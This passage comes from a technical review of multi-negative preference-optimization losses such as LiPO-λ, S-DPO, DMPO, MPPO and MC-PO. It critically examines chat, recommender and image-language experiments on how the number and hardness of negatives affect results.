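| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The ranking model is a poor measure for comparing these losses because Liu and colleagues also used it to label the training data and choose the best checkpoint of each run. It agreed with held-out human choices on only 73% of summaries and 70% of dialogues, so a loss can score higher by fitting the ranking model's errors. PaLM 2, which was not used in training, ranked the methods in nearly the same order. On Reddit, it scored LiPO-λ only 1.2 points above all-pairs DPO, with a 95% interval of about ±1.1 on each score. On dialogue, the lead was 3.1 points, about twice as large as under the ranking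 model.

Human raters saw a bigger difference on Reddit. Shown three summaries side by side, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO's 19% and Plackett–Luce's 16%, with no clear winner in the rest. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. But when Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model and repeated the summary test, raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries 27% of the time and all-pairs DPO's 25%. Most of LiPO-λ's advantage had disappeared, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to today's much stronger models.

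Another comparison used a dataset in which people had ranked three responses per prompt. LiPO-λ came first again, at 27.1% against 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so the lead over all-pairs DPO amounts to about two and a half prompts, counting ties as half.

These comparisons all use lists of eight responses, so they compare losses but don't show the effect of adding negatives. To test that effect, Liu and colleagues varied the list size on the Reddit data. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the list grew. All-pairs DPO and Plackett–Luce improved on their two-response results, but less reliably.

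Unlike the UltraFeedback sweep, this one changes several things at once. With more samples per prompt, the winner is better on average. The labels are also more accurate, because each depends on seven comparisons when there are eight responses and only one when there are two. Either change could improve results even if the extra negatives in the loss don't help.

### The disagreement over softmax

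The two 2024 studies appear to contradict each other. Chen, He and colleagues found that a softmax loss over the whole list matched or beat combined DPO pairs, but the softmax loss that Liu and colleagues tested scored 13 points lower than all-pairs DPO on Reddit.

The likely explanation is the missing exponential in Liu and colleagues' targets, which has a large effect with eight responses. Suppose the ranking model assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to every comparison between two different responses, and each response's comparison with itself counts as a draw. The labels for the eight responses then run from 0.9375 down to 0.0625 in equal steps. The next table gives the target shares for some of the ranks.

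| Target | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels divided by their sum | 0.234 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.016 |
| InfoNCA, α = 0.1 | 0.713 | 0.204 | 0.059 | 0.0001 |
| InfoNCA, α = 0.01 | over 0.9999 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

A flat target would give every response 0.125, so even in this extreme case the raw-label target only mildly favours the best response. Real labels are less certain, which makes the target flatter. At the start of training, the raw-label loss pushes the best response up by 0.109, compared with 0.875 for the top-one softmax loss, and it also pushes up the second, third and fourth responses.

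It also stops pushing early, once the best response's implicit reward is 0.14 above the second's, since log(0.234/0.203) is about 0.14. At that gap, DPO would still push the pair apart with a weight of 0.46. InfoNCA's target gap between the same two responses is 1.25 at α = 0.1 and 12.5 at α = 0.01.

For a loss with a fixed target gap, β determines how far the model moves, because the change in log-probability is the implicit reward divided by β. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.05 throughout. A smaller β would have made the raw-label softmax separate the responses further, so using the same value for both losses may have hurt the softmax loss more than DPO, which has no target gap.

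Liu and colleagues suggest that softmax works best with sparse labels, such as a record of which search result a user clicked, and poorly when every response has a substantial label. InfoNCA with a small α turns ratings into sparse labels, so the studies are compatible. Running InfoNCA on the LiPO lists at several values of α and β would test this explanation.

### Seven negatives, or just a better one

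In late 2024, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) reported a larger test of DPO pairings and introduced a new ranking loss. The team published a revised version the next year as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025), where the loss is named PPA. It trains on a smooth approximation of the search-engine ranking score that LiPO-λ's weights are based on.

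To build lists of eight, the team combined UltraFeedback's four responses with five from a Llama-3 model and scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the two best, the two worst and a random four of the other five. The table averages four win rates against the fine-tuned starting model. Two come from reward models, one of them ArmoRM itself, and two from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and MT-bench.

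| Loss | Pairs compared per prompt | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each | 7 | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 28 | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| Plackett–Luce | – | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| LiPO-λ | 28 | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| PPA | – | 60.2 | 80.8 |

On Mistral-7B, increasing the number of negatives from one to seven raised the average by 12 points, by far the largest effect of extra negatives in these chat experiments. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a larger pool of negatives helps because it reduces the influence of trivial ones. They chose β separately for each loss, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain the gap, but all the losses shared one learning rate.

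But the single negative was always the worst of the eight responses. In the running example, that means training only on A and D, a pair whose weight is 0.018 midway through training. A developer could also avoid this problem by pairing the best response with a random other one, as the usual UltraFeedback recipe does. Zhao and colleagues point out that the best-against-each loss equals the average of this random-pair loss over the possible choices. Without a run on random pairs, we can't tell how much of the 12 points came from having seven negatives and how much from no longer relying on the easiest one.

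Going from 7 pairs to 28 made little difference, with a gain of 0.6 points on the small model and a loss of 1.0 on the large one. The Plackett–Luce loss, which uses the full order, also finished within 0.2 points of best-against-each on both models. This is surprising because the calculation in the section on statistical theory, extended to eight responses, implies that a full ranking carries about six times as much information as the winner alone. The likely reason is that the calculation measures how accurately training recovers the reward of every response, whereas a win rate depends only on whether the model writes good answers. Knowing that the sixth response is better than the seventh may not help the model much in writing them.

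One result suggests that the lower ranks do matter, at least for PPA. When all eight responses were kept but the ranking score counted only the top four positions, the small model's win rate under one reward model fell from 64.3 to 61.9, about the same as with lists of four.

LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO depended on the judge. On both models in the table, and on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, all-pairs DPO scored higher with the two reward models, and LiPO-λ scored higher on the benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo. On Mistral-7B, for example, all-pairs DPO scored 83.3 with ArmoRM and 82.8 on AlpacaEval, while LiPO-λ scored 82.5 and 86.1.

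Human raters preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons and to LiPO-λ in 54%. The study had 300 across three match-ups, so each percentage is based on about 100 comparisons and has a standard error of 5 points. The training settings list a single random seed, so the differences of a point or less between the better losses could easily change with another run.

MPO, which contrasts a group of good responses with a group of bad ones, has the same baseline problem. Gupta and colleagues report that it improves the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by up to about 17.5% over the best earlier method. They say standard DPO implementations pair the best response with the worst, so comparing MPO with such a baseline again changes both the number and the difficulty of the negatives.

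MPO also changes the chosen side. It can split a list at its average rating, which is 6 in the running example, so A and B form the good group and C and D the bad one. Any gain could therefore come from the second good response. A weighted version gives responses more weight the further their ratings are from the average. At the start of training, it pushes hardest on D, the negative a model usually learns to avoid first. Gupta and colleagues also show that MPO produces a wider gap between the implicit rewards of good and bad responses than other losses do, but this gap can widen while both kinds of response become less likely.

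### Unreliable rankings

In most of these experiments, a model rated the responses, and some of the rankings must be wrong. In 2026, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by deliberately corrupting UltraFeedback's rankings, with K = 4. One kind of corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings. The other moves a lower-ranked response to the top, creating a false winner.

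They then used each trained model's implicit rewards to rank four responses to each held-out prompt, and compared the results with the uncorrupted rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The robust loss in the table puts a weight of 0.05 on the least plausible ranking.

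| Training rankings | DPO, 0.6B | Plackett–Luce, 0.6B | Robust, 0.6B | DPO, 8B | Plackett–Luce, 8B | Robust, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-ties swapped in every list | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| False winner in 40% of lists | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| False winner in every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

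With uncorrupted rankings, the 8-billion-parameter model put 68% of pairs in the right order when trained with the Plackett–Luce loss, compared with 66% for DPO. On the small model, Plackett–Luce was slightly worse than DPO. The measure favours Plackett–Luce because it counts the order of all four responses, and DPO on chosen–rejected pairs doesn't train on the whole order. It also doesn't measure which model writes better answers.

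When every list had a false winner, DPO learned almost nothing and Plackett–Luce learned a little more. If the false winner is equally likely to be the second-, third- or fourth-best response, it is truly better than a randomly chosen rival only a third of the time, so a loss that uses only the winner learns mostly from wrong comparisons. Plackett–Luce uses the whole ranking, in which an average of four of the six pairs are still in the right order. S-DPO and InfoNCA with a small α should have the same weakness as DPO, however many negatives they use. But a dataset in which every winner is wrong is unrealistic, and with 40% false winners the losses performed similarly.

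### Longer lists written by the current model

Wu and colleagues also had the current model generate responses during training and used a fixed reward model to rank them. This setting should favour longer lists, since the top-ranked response in a longer list tends to be better.

With the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, though, doubling the list from K = 2 to K = 4 brought no consistent benefit. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's on 61.7% of prompts at both lengths. On the 8-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 67.2% to 65.6%. The share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses also fell, from 7.8% to 5.9% on the small model and from 25.0% to 23.8% on the large one. Wu and colleagues think that a longer list requires the reward model to make finer distinctions, which it gets wrong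 more often.

The robust loss did better and scored highest at K = 4, with 64.1% on the small model and 71.9% on the large one. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness makes longer lists useful. However, the robust loss also helped at K = 2, where its best results were 62.9% and 69.5%, so the two extra responses added 1.2 and 2.4 points. All of these percentages are consistent with an evaluation set of 256 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 3 points. On the large model, Wu and colleagues also tried one more setting of the robust loss at K = 4 than at K = 2, which gave the longer list an extra chance at a high score.

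## Experiments with recommendation and image-language models, up to nineteen negatives

Chat experiments rarely use more than eight responses per prompt, because someone has to write and rate each one. Negatives are easier to get for recommenders. When a listener picks one artist, any of the thousands of others can serve as a negative without being rated. Negatives are nearly as easy to get for images, since a developer can crop or mask a photograph in many ways, or swap it for a different one.

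The S-DPO experiments measure HitRatio@1, the share of test prompts on which the model, choosing from the candidates listed in the prompt, names the title the user picked next. Most of the published LastFM figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,500 prompts, which would give each hit ratio a standard error of about 0.01.

### S-DPO with one to fifteen negatives

Chen, Tan and colleagues trained S-DPO on LastFM with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 random negatives, keeping β at 1. They report that the hit ratio kept improving with more negatives. All the runs made the same number of passes over the data, so longer lists used more compute. Like the UltraFeedback sweep, this experiment supports using extra negatives when prompts are scarce, but it doesn't compare them with other uses of the same compute.

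They also compared S-DPO with DPO using the same number of negatives, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

| Loss | Negatives | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.6342 | 0.4947 | 0.6381 |
| DPO | 3 | 0.6413 | 0.4947 | 0.6628 |
| S-DPO | 3 | 0.6477 | 0.5263 | 0.6661 |

On LastFM, two more negatives add 0.7 points to DPO and switching to the softmax adds another 0.6, but both gains are smaller than the standard error. On Goodreads, nearly all of the gain comes from the extra negatives and very little from the softmax. MovieLens seems to show the opposite, but its figures are consistent with a test set of only 95 prompts, which would make S-DPO's lead three correct answers. Three negatives probably help a little, but these results can't show whether S-DPO uses them better than DPO does.

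### Three losses with up to nineteen negatives

In 2026, Hu and colleagues extended the LastFM sweep to nineteen negatives and ran it with three losses. Two of them, S-DPO and DMPO, are familiar from the running example. The third is MPPO, which comes from work on chat models by Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MPPO*. It has no reference model and no β. Each response's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

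p = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]^(1/T)

and the best-performing version of the loss is

−log σ( N · p_chosen − Σ p_j )

where N is the number of negatives (K − 1) and the sum runs over them.

The table gives the hit ratios that Hu and colleagues state for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Loss | 1 negative | Best result | 15 negatives | 19 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
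| DMPO | 0.6218 | 0.6332 (3 negatives) | 0.5847 | 0.5936 |
| MPPO | – | 0.6922 (5 negatives) | – | 0.6649 |
| S-DPO | 0.6389 | 0.6754 (19 negatives) | – | 0.6754 |

DMPO gets worse after three negatives even though its training loss keeps falling, a pattern that Hu and colleagues call preference optimization collapse. MPPO peaks at five negatives, stays close to that level at eight and then declines. Only S-DPO is still improving at nineteen negatives.

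The first column gives a measure of noise. With a single negative, DMPO and S-DPO are both exactly the DPO loss, yet the two runs differ by 1.7 points. MPPO varies about as much, scoring 0.6597 in its main experiment with fifteen negatives and 0.6745 in a repeat on different hardware. DMPO's fall of 4.9 points from its peak is much too large to dismiss as noise, and S-DPO's rise of 3.7 points is probably real too. MPPO's fall of 2.7 points is less certain, and DMPO's small improvement between one and three negatives could easily be chance.

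S-DPO scaled most steadily, and its score never fell as negatives were added. But MPPO with five negatives finished 1.7 points above S-DPO with nineteen, while scoring six responses per prompt instead of twenty. That lead is no larger than the gap between the two identical DPO runs, so it doesn't show that MPPO is better. Still, a developer who chose S-DPO for its steady scaling would have used fourteen more negatives per prompt and probably gained nothing over MPPO.

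This evidence all comes from one dataset. Hu and colleagues also tested Goodreads and Steam, but their DMPO figures for those two are swapped between tables. The task also differs from the one DMPO was built for, in which Bai and colleagues showed the model two titles at a time and asked it to order them. Each wrong answer was therefore the right answer reversed. Their negatives were items the user had rated 3 or lower out of 5, rather than random titles from a catalogue.

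### Do easy negatives explain the collapse?

Hu and colleagues blame the easy negatives, which make up more and more of the update as the list grows.

To check this against the pushes, suppose the chosen title has an implicit reward of 0, one hard negative has a reward of 1, and every other negative has a reward of −5. The table gives the downward push on the hard negative.

| Negatives in the list | DMPO | S-DPO |
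|---|---|---|
| 1 (the hard one) | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 (one hard, two easy) | 0.016 | 0.728 |
| 15 (one hard, fourteen easy) | 0.0007 | 0.713 |

Under DMPO, the hard negative receives about a thousandth of the downward push when grouped with fourteen easy negatives that it would receive alone. Under S-DPO, it receives almost as much as it would alone, and the fourteen easy negatives together receive only 3% of the total downward push. The explanation therefore fits both curves.

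As in the running example, though, the shared weight matters more than dividing the push among titles. The division reduces the push on the hard negative by a factor of 15, while the shared weight falls by a factor of 73, so DMPO treats the prompt as nearly solved.

AdamW can make up for a gradient that is small everywhere, but it can't correct the relative weights of prompts. With fifteen negatives, DMPO gives the prompt above only 1.5 times the weight of a prompt whose negatives are all easy, while S-DPO gives it 8 times the weight. Much of DMPO's gradient in each batch therefore comes from prompts the model has already learned.

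The training records are consistent with this. Late in training with DMPO, the chosen title had a higher implicit reward than every negative in only 42.8% of cases. In the other 57%, at least one negative had an equal or higher reward, which a loss based on the average can easily fail to reflect.

DynamicPO, the remedy Hu and colleagues propose, provides a second check. It trains mainly on negatives near the chosen title and adjusts β for each prompt. If easy negatives cause the damage, removing them should help DMPO a great deal and S-DPO hardly at all. With nineteen negatives available, DynamicPO raised DMPO from 0.5936 to 0.6854 and S-DPO from 0.6754 to 0.6842. The three losses then scored within 1.7 points of one another, with MPPO highest at 0.7010.

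### What the number of negatives does inside MPPO

MPPO also compares the chosen response with an average, but it holds up better because it pushes down harder on negatives with higher p. Its loss can be rewritten as −log σ(N × gap), where the gap is p_chosen minus the negatives' average p. All the negatives share one weight, as in DMPO, but p is a probability, so a small change in a response's average log-probability changes p in proportion to p itself. A title with p = 0.7 therefore gets seven times the push of a title with p = 0.1. If one negative is at 0.7 and fourteen are at 0.1, the one at 0.7 gets a third of the total downward push, whereas DMPO would give it a fifteenth.

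The factor N, like β in DPO, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes solved prompts from unsolved ones. The gap always lies between −1 and 1, so with one negative the weight on a prompt can only range from 0.27, for a prompt the model has completely solved, to 0.73, for one it has completely wrong. With five negatives the range is 0.007 to 0.993. If Hu and colleagues used the published formula unchanged, the points on their MPPO scaling curve differ in sharpness as well as in number of negatives, and the peak at five might be due to the sharpness. A few more runs with N × gap replaced by a fixed multiple of the gap would settle this.

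The same arithmetic helps explain an odd result from the original chat experiments. Xie and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on UltraFeedback and compared versions of their loss on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to 500 difficult questions. With one random negative, the win rate was 19.1%. With three negatives in the merged formula above, it was 21.6%, a gain not much larger than its sampling error. With three negatives in separate terms, each of the form −log σ(p_chosen − p_j), it was only 5.1%.

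This result probably doesn't apply to DPO, although it looks like strong evidence against splitting a list into pairs. The average token likelihoods plotted for these runs stay at roughly 0.4 or below, so the gap between two responses could not exceed about 0.4. The weight on a correctly ordered pair therefore could not fall below about 0.40, compared with 0.5 for a tie, and the separate terms kept pushing down bad responses long after the model had learned to avoid them. DPO's weights shrink towards zero once the model has learned this, and DPO that paired the best response with each of the others did reasonably well in the other chat experiments.

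### Mistaken and borrowed negatives

A user who hasn't played an album may never have heard of it. Some random negatives will therefore be albums the user would have liked, and longer lists contain more of them. If 2% of random negatives are albums the user would have liked, a list of fifteen contains at least one 26% of the time.

Losses that favour hard negatives make this worse, because a good recommender gives a high score to a title the user would like, and the softmax then lowers that score the most. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) argues that hard negatives are therefore dangerous for DPO in particular, since DPO lowers the losing item's probability.

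S-DPO's steady rise doesn't show that the danger is small, because HitRatio@1 also counts only one title as correct, the one the user happened to pick next. A model that has learned to avoid other titles the user would enjoy isn't penalized on this test and may even score higher.

To reduce the compute needed to score many negatives, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, add the negatives of similar users in the same mini-batch to each user's own, and reuse the log-probabilities the model has already computed for them. With sixteen users in a batch, three negatives each and a fifth of the other users counted as similar, each user gets twelve negatives, while the model scores only three per user.

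The model computes a borrowed log-probability from another user's listening history, so that value may be a poor guide to how likely the model is to recommend the title to this user. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict borrowing to users with similar tastes. They report a 13% improvement from their whole method, but the borrowed negatives may account for only part of the gain, because the method also drops the reference model and varies the margin by which the chosen title must outscore the negatives.

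### Several liked items

Zhu, Steck and colleagues built Mult-DPO for the many users who like more than one item. They tested it by having the model rank the whole catalogue instead of a short list. They scored the ranking with NDCG@5, the search-engine score from the section on losses, computed over the top five places and divided by the best possible score, so a perfect ranking gets 1. The table gives results for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035.

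| Method | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.1109 | 0.0747 | 0.1228 |
| DPO, one liked item, one negative | 0.0870 | 0.0559 | 0.0915 |
| DMPO, one liked item, several negatives | 0.0932 | 0.0562 | 0.0981 |
| S-DPO, one liked item, several negatives | 0.1181 | 0.0631 | 0.1043 |
| DPO, every liked item against every negative | 0.1252 | 0.0672 | 0.1147 |
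| Mult-DPO | 0.1288 | 0.0751 | 0.1369 |

Extra negatives help far more here than on LastFM's short lists. S-DPO beats single-negative DPO by 36% on Goodreads and by 13 to 14% on the other two datasets, whereas three negatives raised the LastFM hit ratio by only 2%. This makes sense because the correct title now competes with every other title in the catalogue, and one random negative provides little information about the rest.

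Plain fine-tuning, in the first row, did better than DPO with one negative on all three datasets and better than S-DPO on two of them. The extra negatives therefore mostly reversed a drop in performance that preference training seems to have caused. Mult-DPO matched fine-tuning on MovieLens and beat it on the other two datasets.

The last two rows use the same liked items and negatives, so they differ only in the loss. Mult-DPO leads by about one standard error on Goodreads and by a clear margin on Reddit, where several users' recommendations in one conversation all count as correct. Moving from S-DPO to all-pairs DPO, which adds the other liked items, also improves every column. A developer with several good answers per prompt should probably use them before collecting more bad ones.

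Zhu and colleagues also tried four levels of preference, based on users' star ratings, instead of two. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised NDCG@5 on MovieLens from 0.0650 to 0.0732. The result fits the calculation that the order of the responses carries more information than their number, though the chat experiments supported that calculation much more weakly.

### Negative images

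Image-language models often describe things that aren't in the picture they are asked about. To reduce this, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose MISP-DPO in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*. The method keeps a good response fixed and uses the top-one softmax loss to make it more likely with the right picture than with several wrong ones, so the negatives are wrong images rather than worse responses. It also adds an ordinary DPO term on a pair of text responses.

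In DPO's derivation, Z(x) cancels because the responses share a prompt. The image loss compares different images, and the image is part of the prompt, so each image has its own Z and the terms don't cancel. The derivation that justifies S-DPO therefore doesn't apply to the image loss, even though the two losses have the same form.

Results improved up to three negative images and then levelled off. With five, accuracy fell on HallusionBench, a test of visual and factual errors. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra images were redundant or of low quality. This is plausible because their method picks images one at a time, starting with the most informative, so the fourth and fifth are usually weaker than the first three. The experiment therefore varied the quality of the negatives along with their number.

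Increasing the number of negatives did little by itself. The next table gives the percentage of answers that contained a hallucination on MMHalBench, a set of questions about pictures. The percentages are consistent with 96 questions, so one answer changes the result by about one percentage point.

| Training | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Qwen 2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on text only | 37.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% |
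| With three random negative images | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| With three selected images (MISP-DPO) | 32.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% |

Three random images made one model five answers worse and the other two only slightly better.

Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, got some benefit from slightly longer lists by ordering the images. They cover progressively more of an important object in the picture and train with the Plackett–Luce loss to make the response less likely as the object disappears. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the picture fell from 7.3% with three images to 6.7% with four and 5.3% with five, counting the original. If the test has 300 descriptions, as the percentages suggest, five images gave six fewer such descriptions than three. The model scored 6.3% before any preference training, so training with three images made it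 worse on this benchmark. Scores on the other two benchmarks barely changed between four images and five.

Here too, the difficulty of the negatives changes with the length of the list. The nearest negative has half the object covered in a list of three, but only a quarter covered in a list of five.

LPOI also reports one of the few comparisons at equal compute. After 20 hours of training on one graphics card, its model hallucinated on 38% of MMHalBench questions, against 42% for a method with a single cropped image and 51% for DPO on text. The longer list therefore gave better results even after accounting for its extra compute, although LPOI's careful masking may explain much of the improvement.

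The two image studies disagree less than they seem to. Performance peaked at three negatives in one study, while in the other it was still improving on one benchmark at four, the most tested, and neither study supports using close to fifteen.

### How much carries over to chat

S-DPO's training is unusually similar to its test. As Chen, Tan and colleagues define the task, the prompt shows the model a list of candidates, the negatives come from that same list, and the test is to choose from such a list. Each added negative therefore brings the loss closer to what the hit ratio measures. A chat model has to write an answer rather than choose one from a list, and lowering the probability of fifteen particular essays does not address the many other bad essays it could write.

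Titles also recur in recommendation data, where the same album can be a negative for hundreds of users. The model therefore trains repeatedly on who does and doesn't pick it, while a chat response usually appears under only one prompt. And when a task has a single correct answer, pushing every other candidate down is right by definition. In chat, the second-best response may be very good, but the top-one softmax loss pushes down a response rated 7 along with one rated 2. A longer list will usually contain more of these highly rated responses.

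S-DPO's experiments also use a larger β (1) than most of the chat experiments, which use 0.01 to 0.1. At those smaller values, S-DPO's protection against easy negatives would take longer to appear.

DMPO's failure is more likely to carry over to chat, because it follows from the formula and needs only a list that mixes easy and hard negatives. UltraFeedback's lists often contain such a mix, since some responses come from very weak models. S-DPO's steady improvement up to nineteen negatives is much harder to extend to chat. Hu and colleagues leave dialogue and instruction-following to future work, and the image studies, whose responses are at least full sentences, tried no more than five negatives.

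## Experiments that vary how hard the negatives are

Adding negatives usually changes their difficulty too, because a longer list is more likely to contain a hard one. Some studies separate number from difficulty by fixing the pool of candidates and changing only the rule that picks from it, though they don't all define "hard" the same way.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

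| Negative | Likely under the current model | Close in rating | Similar in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | if the model is weak | no | yes |
| "Canberra." | yes | yes | no |
| "The capital Australia of is Canberra." | no | no | yes |
| "Sydney, its largest city." | if the model is weak | no | no |

A selection rule based on one column can therefore pick negatives that are easy by another. Only the first column changes during training.

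That first meaning also has two versions, one based on raw likelihood and one on implicit reward, and they can give different hard negatives. Suppose training has moved one negative's log-probability from −4 to −5 and another's from −12 to −9. The first is still far more likely, but the second has the higher implicit reward, which the DPO and softmax losses use.

### Picking a few negatives out of fifteen

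DynamicPO, the recommendation method from Hu and colleagues, uses raw likelihood. For each prompt and each training step, it does the following:

1. Compute the current log-likelihood of the chosen title and of all fifteen negatives.
2. If any negatives are more likely than the chosen title, keep those and drop the rest.
3. If there are none, sort the negatives into three clusters by log-likelihood and keep the most likely cluster.
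4. Give each kept negative its own β, between half and one and a half times the base value, with lower values for harder negatives.

For example, six negatives might have log-likelihoods of −5, −6, −9, −10, −16 and −18. If the chosen title's log-likelihood is −5.5, the rule keeps only the negative at −5. If it is −4, no negative is more likely than the chosen title, so the rule keeps the top cluster, −5 and −6.

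The table gives hit ratios on LastFM for DMPO, the loss that averages the negatives' implicit rewards.

| Negatives used, out of fifteen | Hit ratio |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5848 |
| All, with adjusted β | 0.5884 |
| DynamicPO without the clustering step | 0.6549 |
| DynamicPO without the "more likely than chosen" step | 0.6621 |
| DynamicPO with fixed β | 0.6593 |
| DynamicPO | 0.6661 |
| The 2 most likely | 0.6452 |
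| The 3 most likely | 0.6492 |
| The 4 most likely | 0.6476 |

Removing both selection stages lowers performance by nearly eight points, so selection clearly matters here. Either stage alone recovers most of that loss, and the versions that keep at least one stage differ by no more than the 1.7 points that separated two identical DPO runs in the same study. Adjusting β alone has almost no effect, which isn't surprising because a lower β weakens the immediate push on the log-probability of a negative that is already well ahead of the chosen title.

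Hu and colleagues conclude that selecting negatives adaptively works better than using a fixed number of them. DynamicPO keeps 3.4 negatives on average, so the fixed numbers tested are a sensible comparison, but its 1.7-point lead over the best of them is weak evidence for that conclusion.

In the scaling experiment described earlier, DMPO scored 0.6332 with three random negatives. Cutting the list from fifteen negatives to three random ones therefore gives about three quarters of the improvement from keeping the three most likely ones. Most of the gain seems to come from shortening the list, because DMPO handles long lists badly, and a smaller part from choosing hard negatives.

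DynamicPO's diagnosis also relies on raw likelihood. Under DMPO, the share of negatives that are hard by this measure rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, but in a list of fifteen, both figures amount to about one hard negative per prompt. A title that was very popular before preference training can stay in this group even when its implicit reward has fallen, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the loss has pushed in the wrong direction.

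### Sampling by implicit reward

Chat experiments offer a cleaner test, because one of them varies the number of negatives and the selection rule separately. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats negatives as a way to estimate a normalising sum. The gradient of that sum's logarithm is an average over responses, weighted by e^(implicit reward). Contrastive divergence, an older method for fitting unnormalised models, suggests estimating this average by drawing responses with probability proportional to their weights. The paper's method, MC-PO, draws a negative this way from the candidates for each prompt and then applies the usual loss.

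In the running example midway through training, MC-PO would draw B 61% of the time, C 37% and D 2%, the same shares that the softmax loss gives the three negatives. With a single negative, MC-PO also applies the DPO weight, which favours hard negatives too. B therefore gets 70% of the expected downward push, compared with 57% when DPO picks a negative at random. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are 0, so MC-PO is equally likely to draw any of the three.

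The candidates came from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various models. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the top response as the chosen one, dropped the second and kept the other five as candidates. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds.

| Negatives in the loss | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
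|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 66.2 |

Going from one random negative to three adds less than a point on either benchmark. With MC-PO's negatives, the same change adds 1.6 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on the other. One MC-PO negative also does better than three random ones. The runs with one random negative had standard deviations above 2 points across seeds, but with three negatives, MC-PO's advantage is several times larger than the spread in either group.

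DPO with the chosen response paired with each candidate took four times as long to train and scored 34.2 and 59.6, about the same as DPO with one random negative. MC-PO adds about 30% to DPO's training time because the model scores the candidates before picking one. So on these lists, running a forward pass on all the candidates and training on one or a few of them was better than training on all of them.

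Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried always taking the candidate with the highest implicit reward, and always taking the one with the lowest. Taking the lowest gave the worst and most variable results, while taking the highest did about as well as sampling when all five candidates were available. Sampling and taking the highest both lost much of their advantage when they removed the better-ranked candidates, so a negative has to be reasonably good as well as likely.

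When one model wrote all the candidates, MC-PO beat DPO by only 0.8 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.5 points with Nectar's candidates. On AlpacaEval 2, it led by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.1 with Nectar's. Chen, Liu and colleagues say that selection works less well on candidates from one model because they lack variety, but only the Arena-Hard result fits this explanation.

### Near-copies and variety

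Similarity in wording is a much worse guide for choosing negatives. In another test, Chen, Liu and colleagues added to each list a copy of the chosen response with two tokens swapped. Always using this copy as the negative reduced the model's win rates to 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2% on Arena-Hard. Lowering the probability of a near-copy can also lower the probability of the chosen response, as the next section discusses.

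With the copy as one candidate among six, random DPO scored 23.6 and 50.5, while MC-PO scored 29.0 and 58.1. MC-PO was only partly protected, since it still scored 6 to 7 points lower than with clean lists. Its formula implies that it would at first pick the copy about as often as any other candidate, and the copy's implicit reward may rise along with that of the response it copies.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, look for variety instead. They sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored them with a reward model and took the best as chosen. They compared three ways to pick the negatives:

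- Bottom-k takes the lowest-rated responses.
- Coreset groups the responses into clusters by meaning and takes the lowest-rated one from each cluster.
- Opt-Select looks for a set of negatives such that every poor response is close in meaning to at least one of them. It gives worse responses more weight.

| Selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
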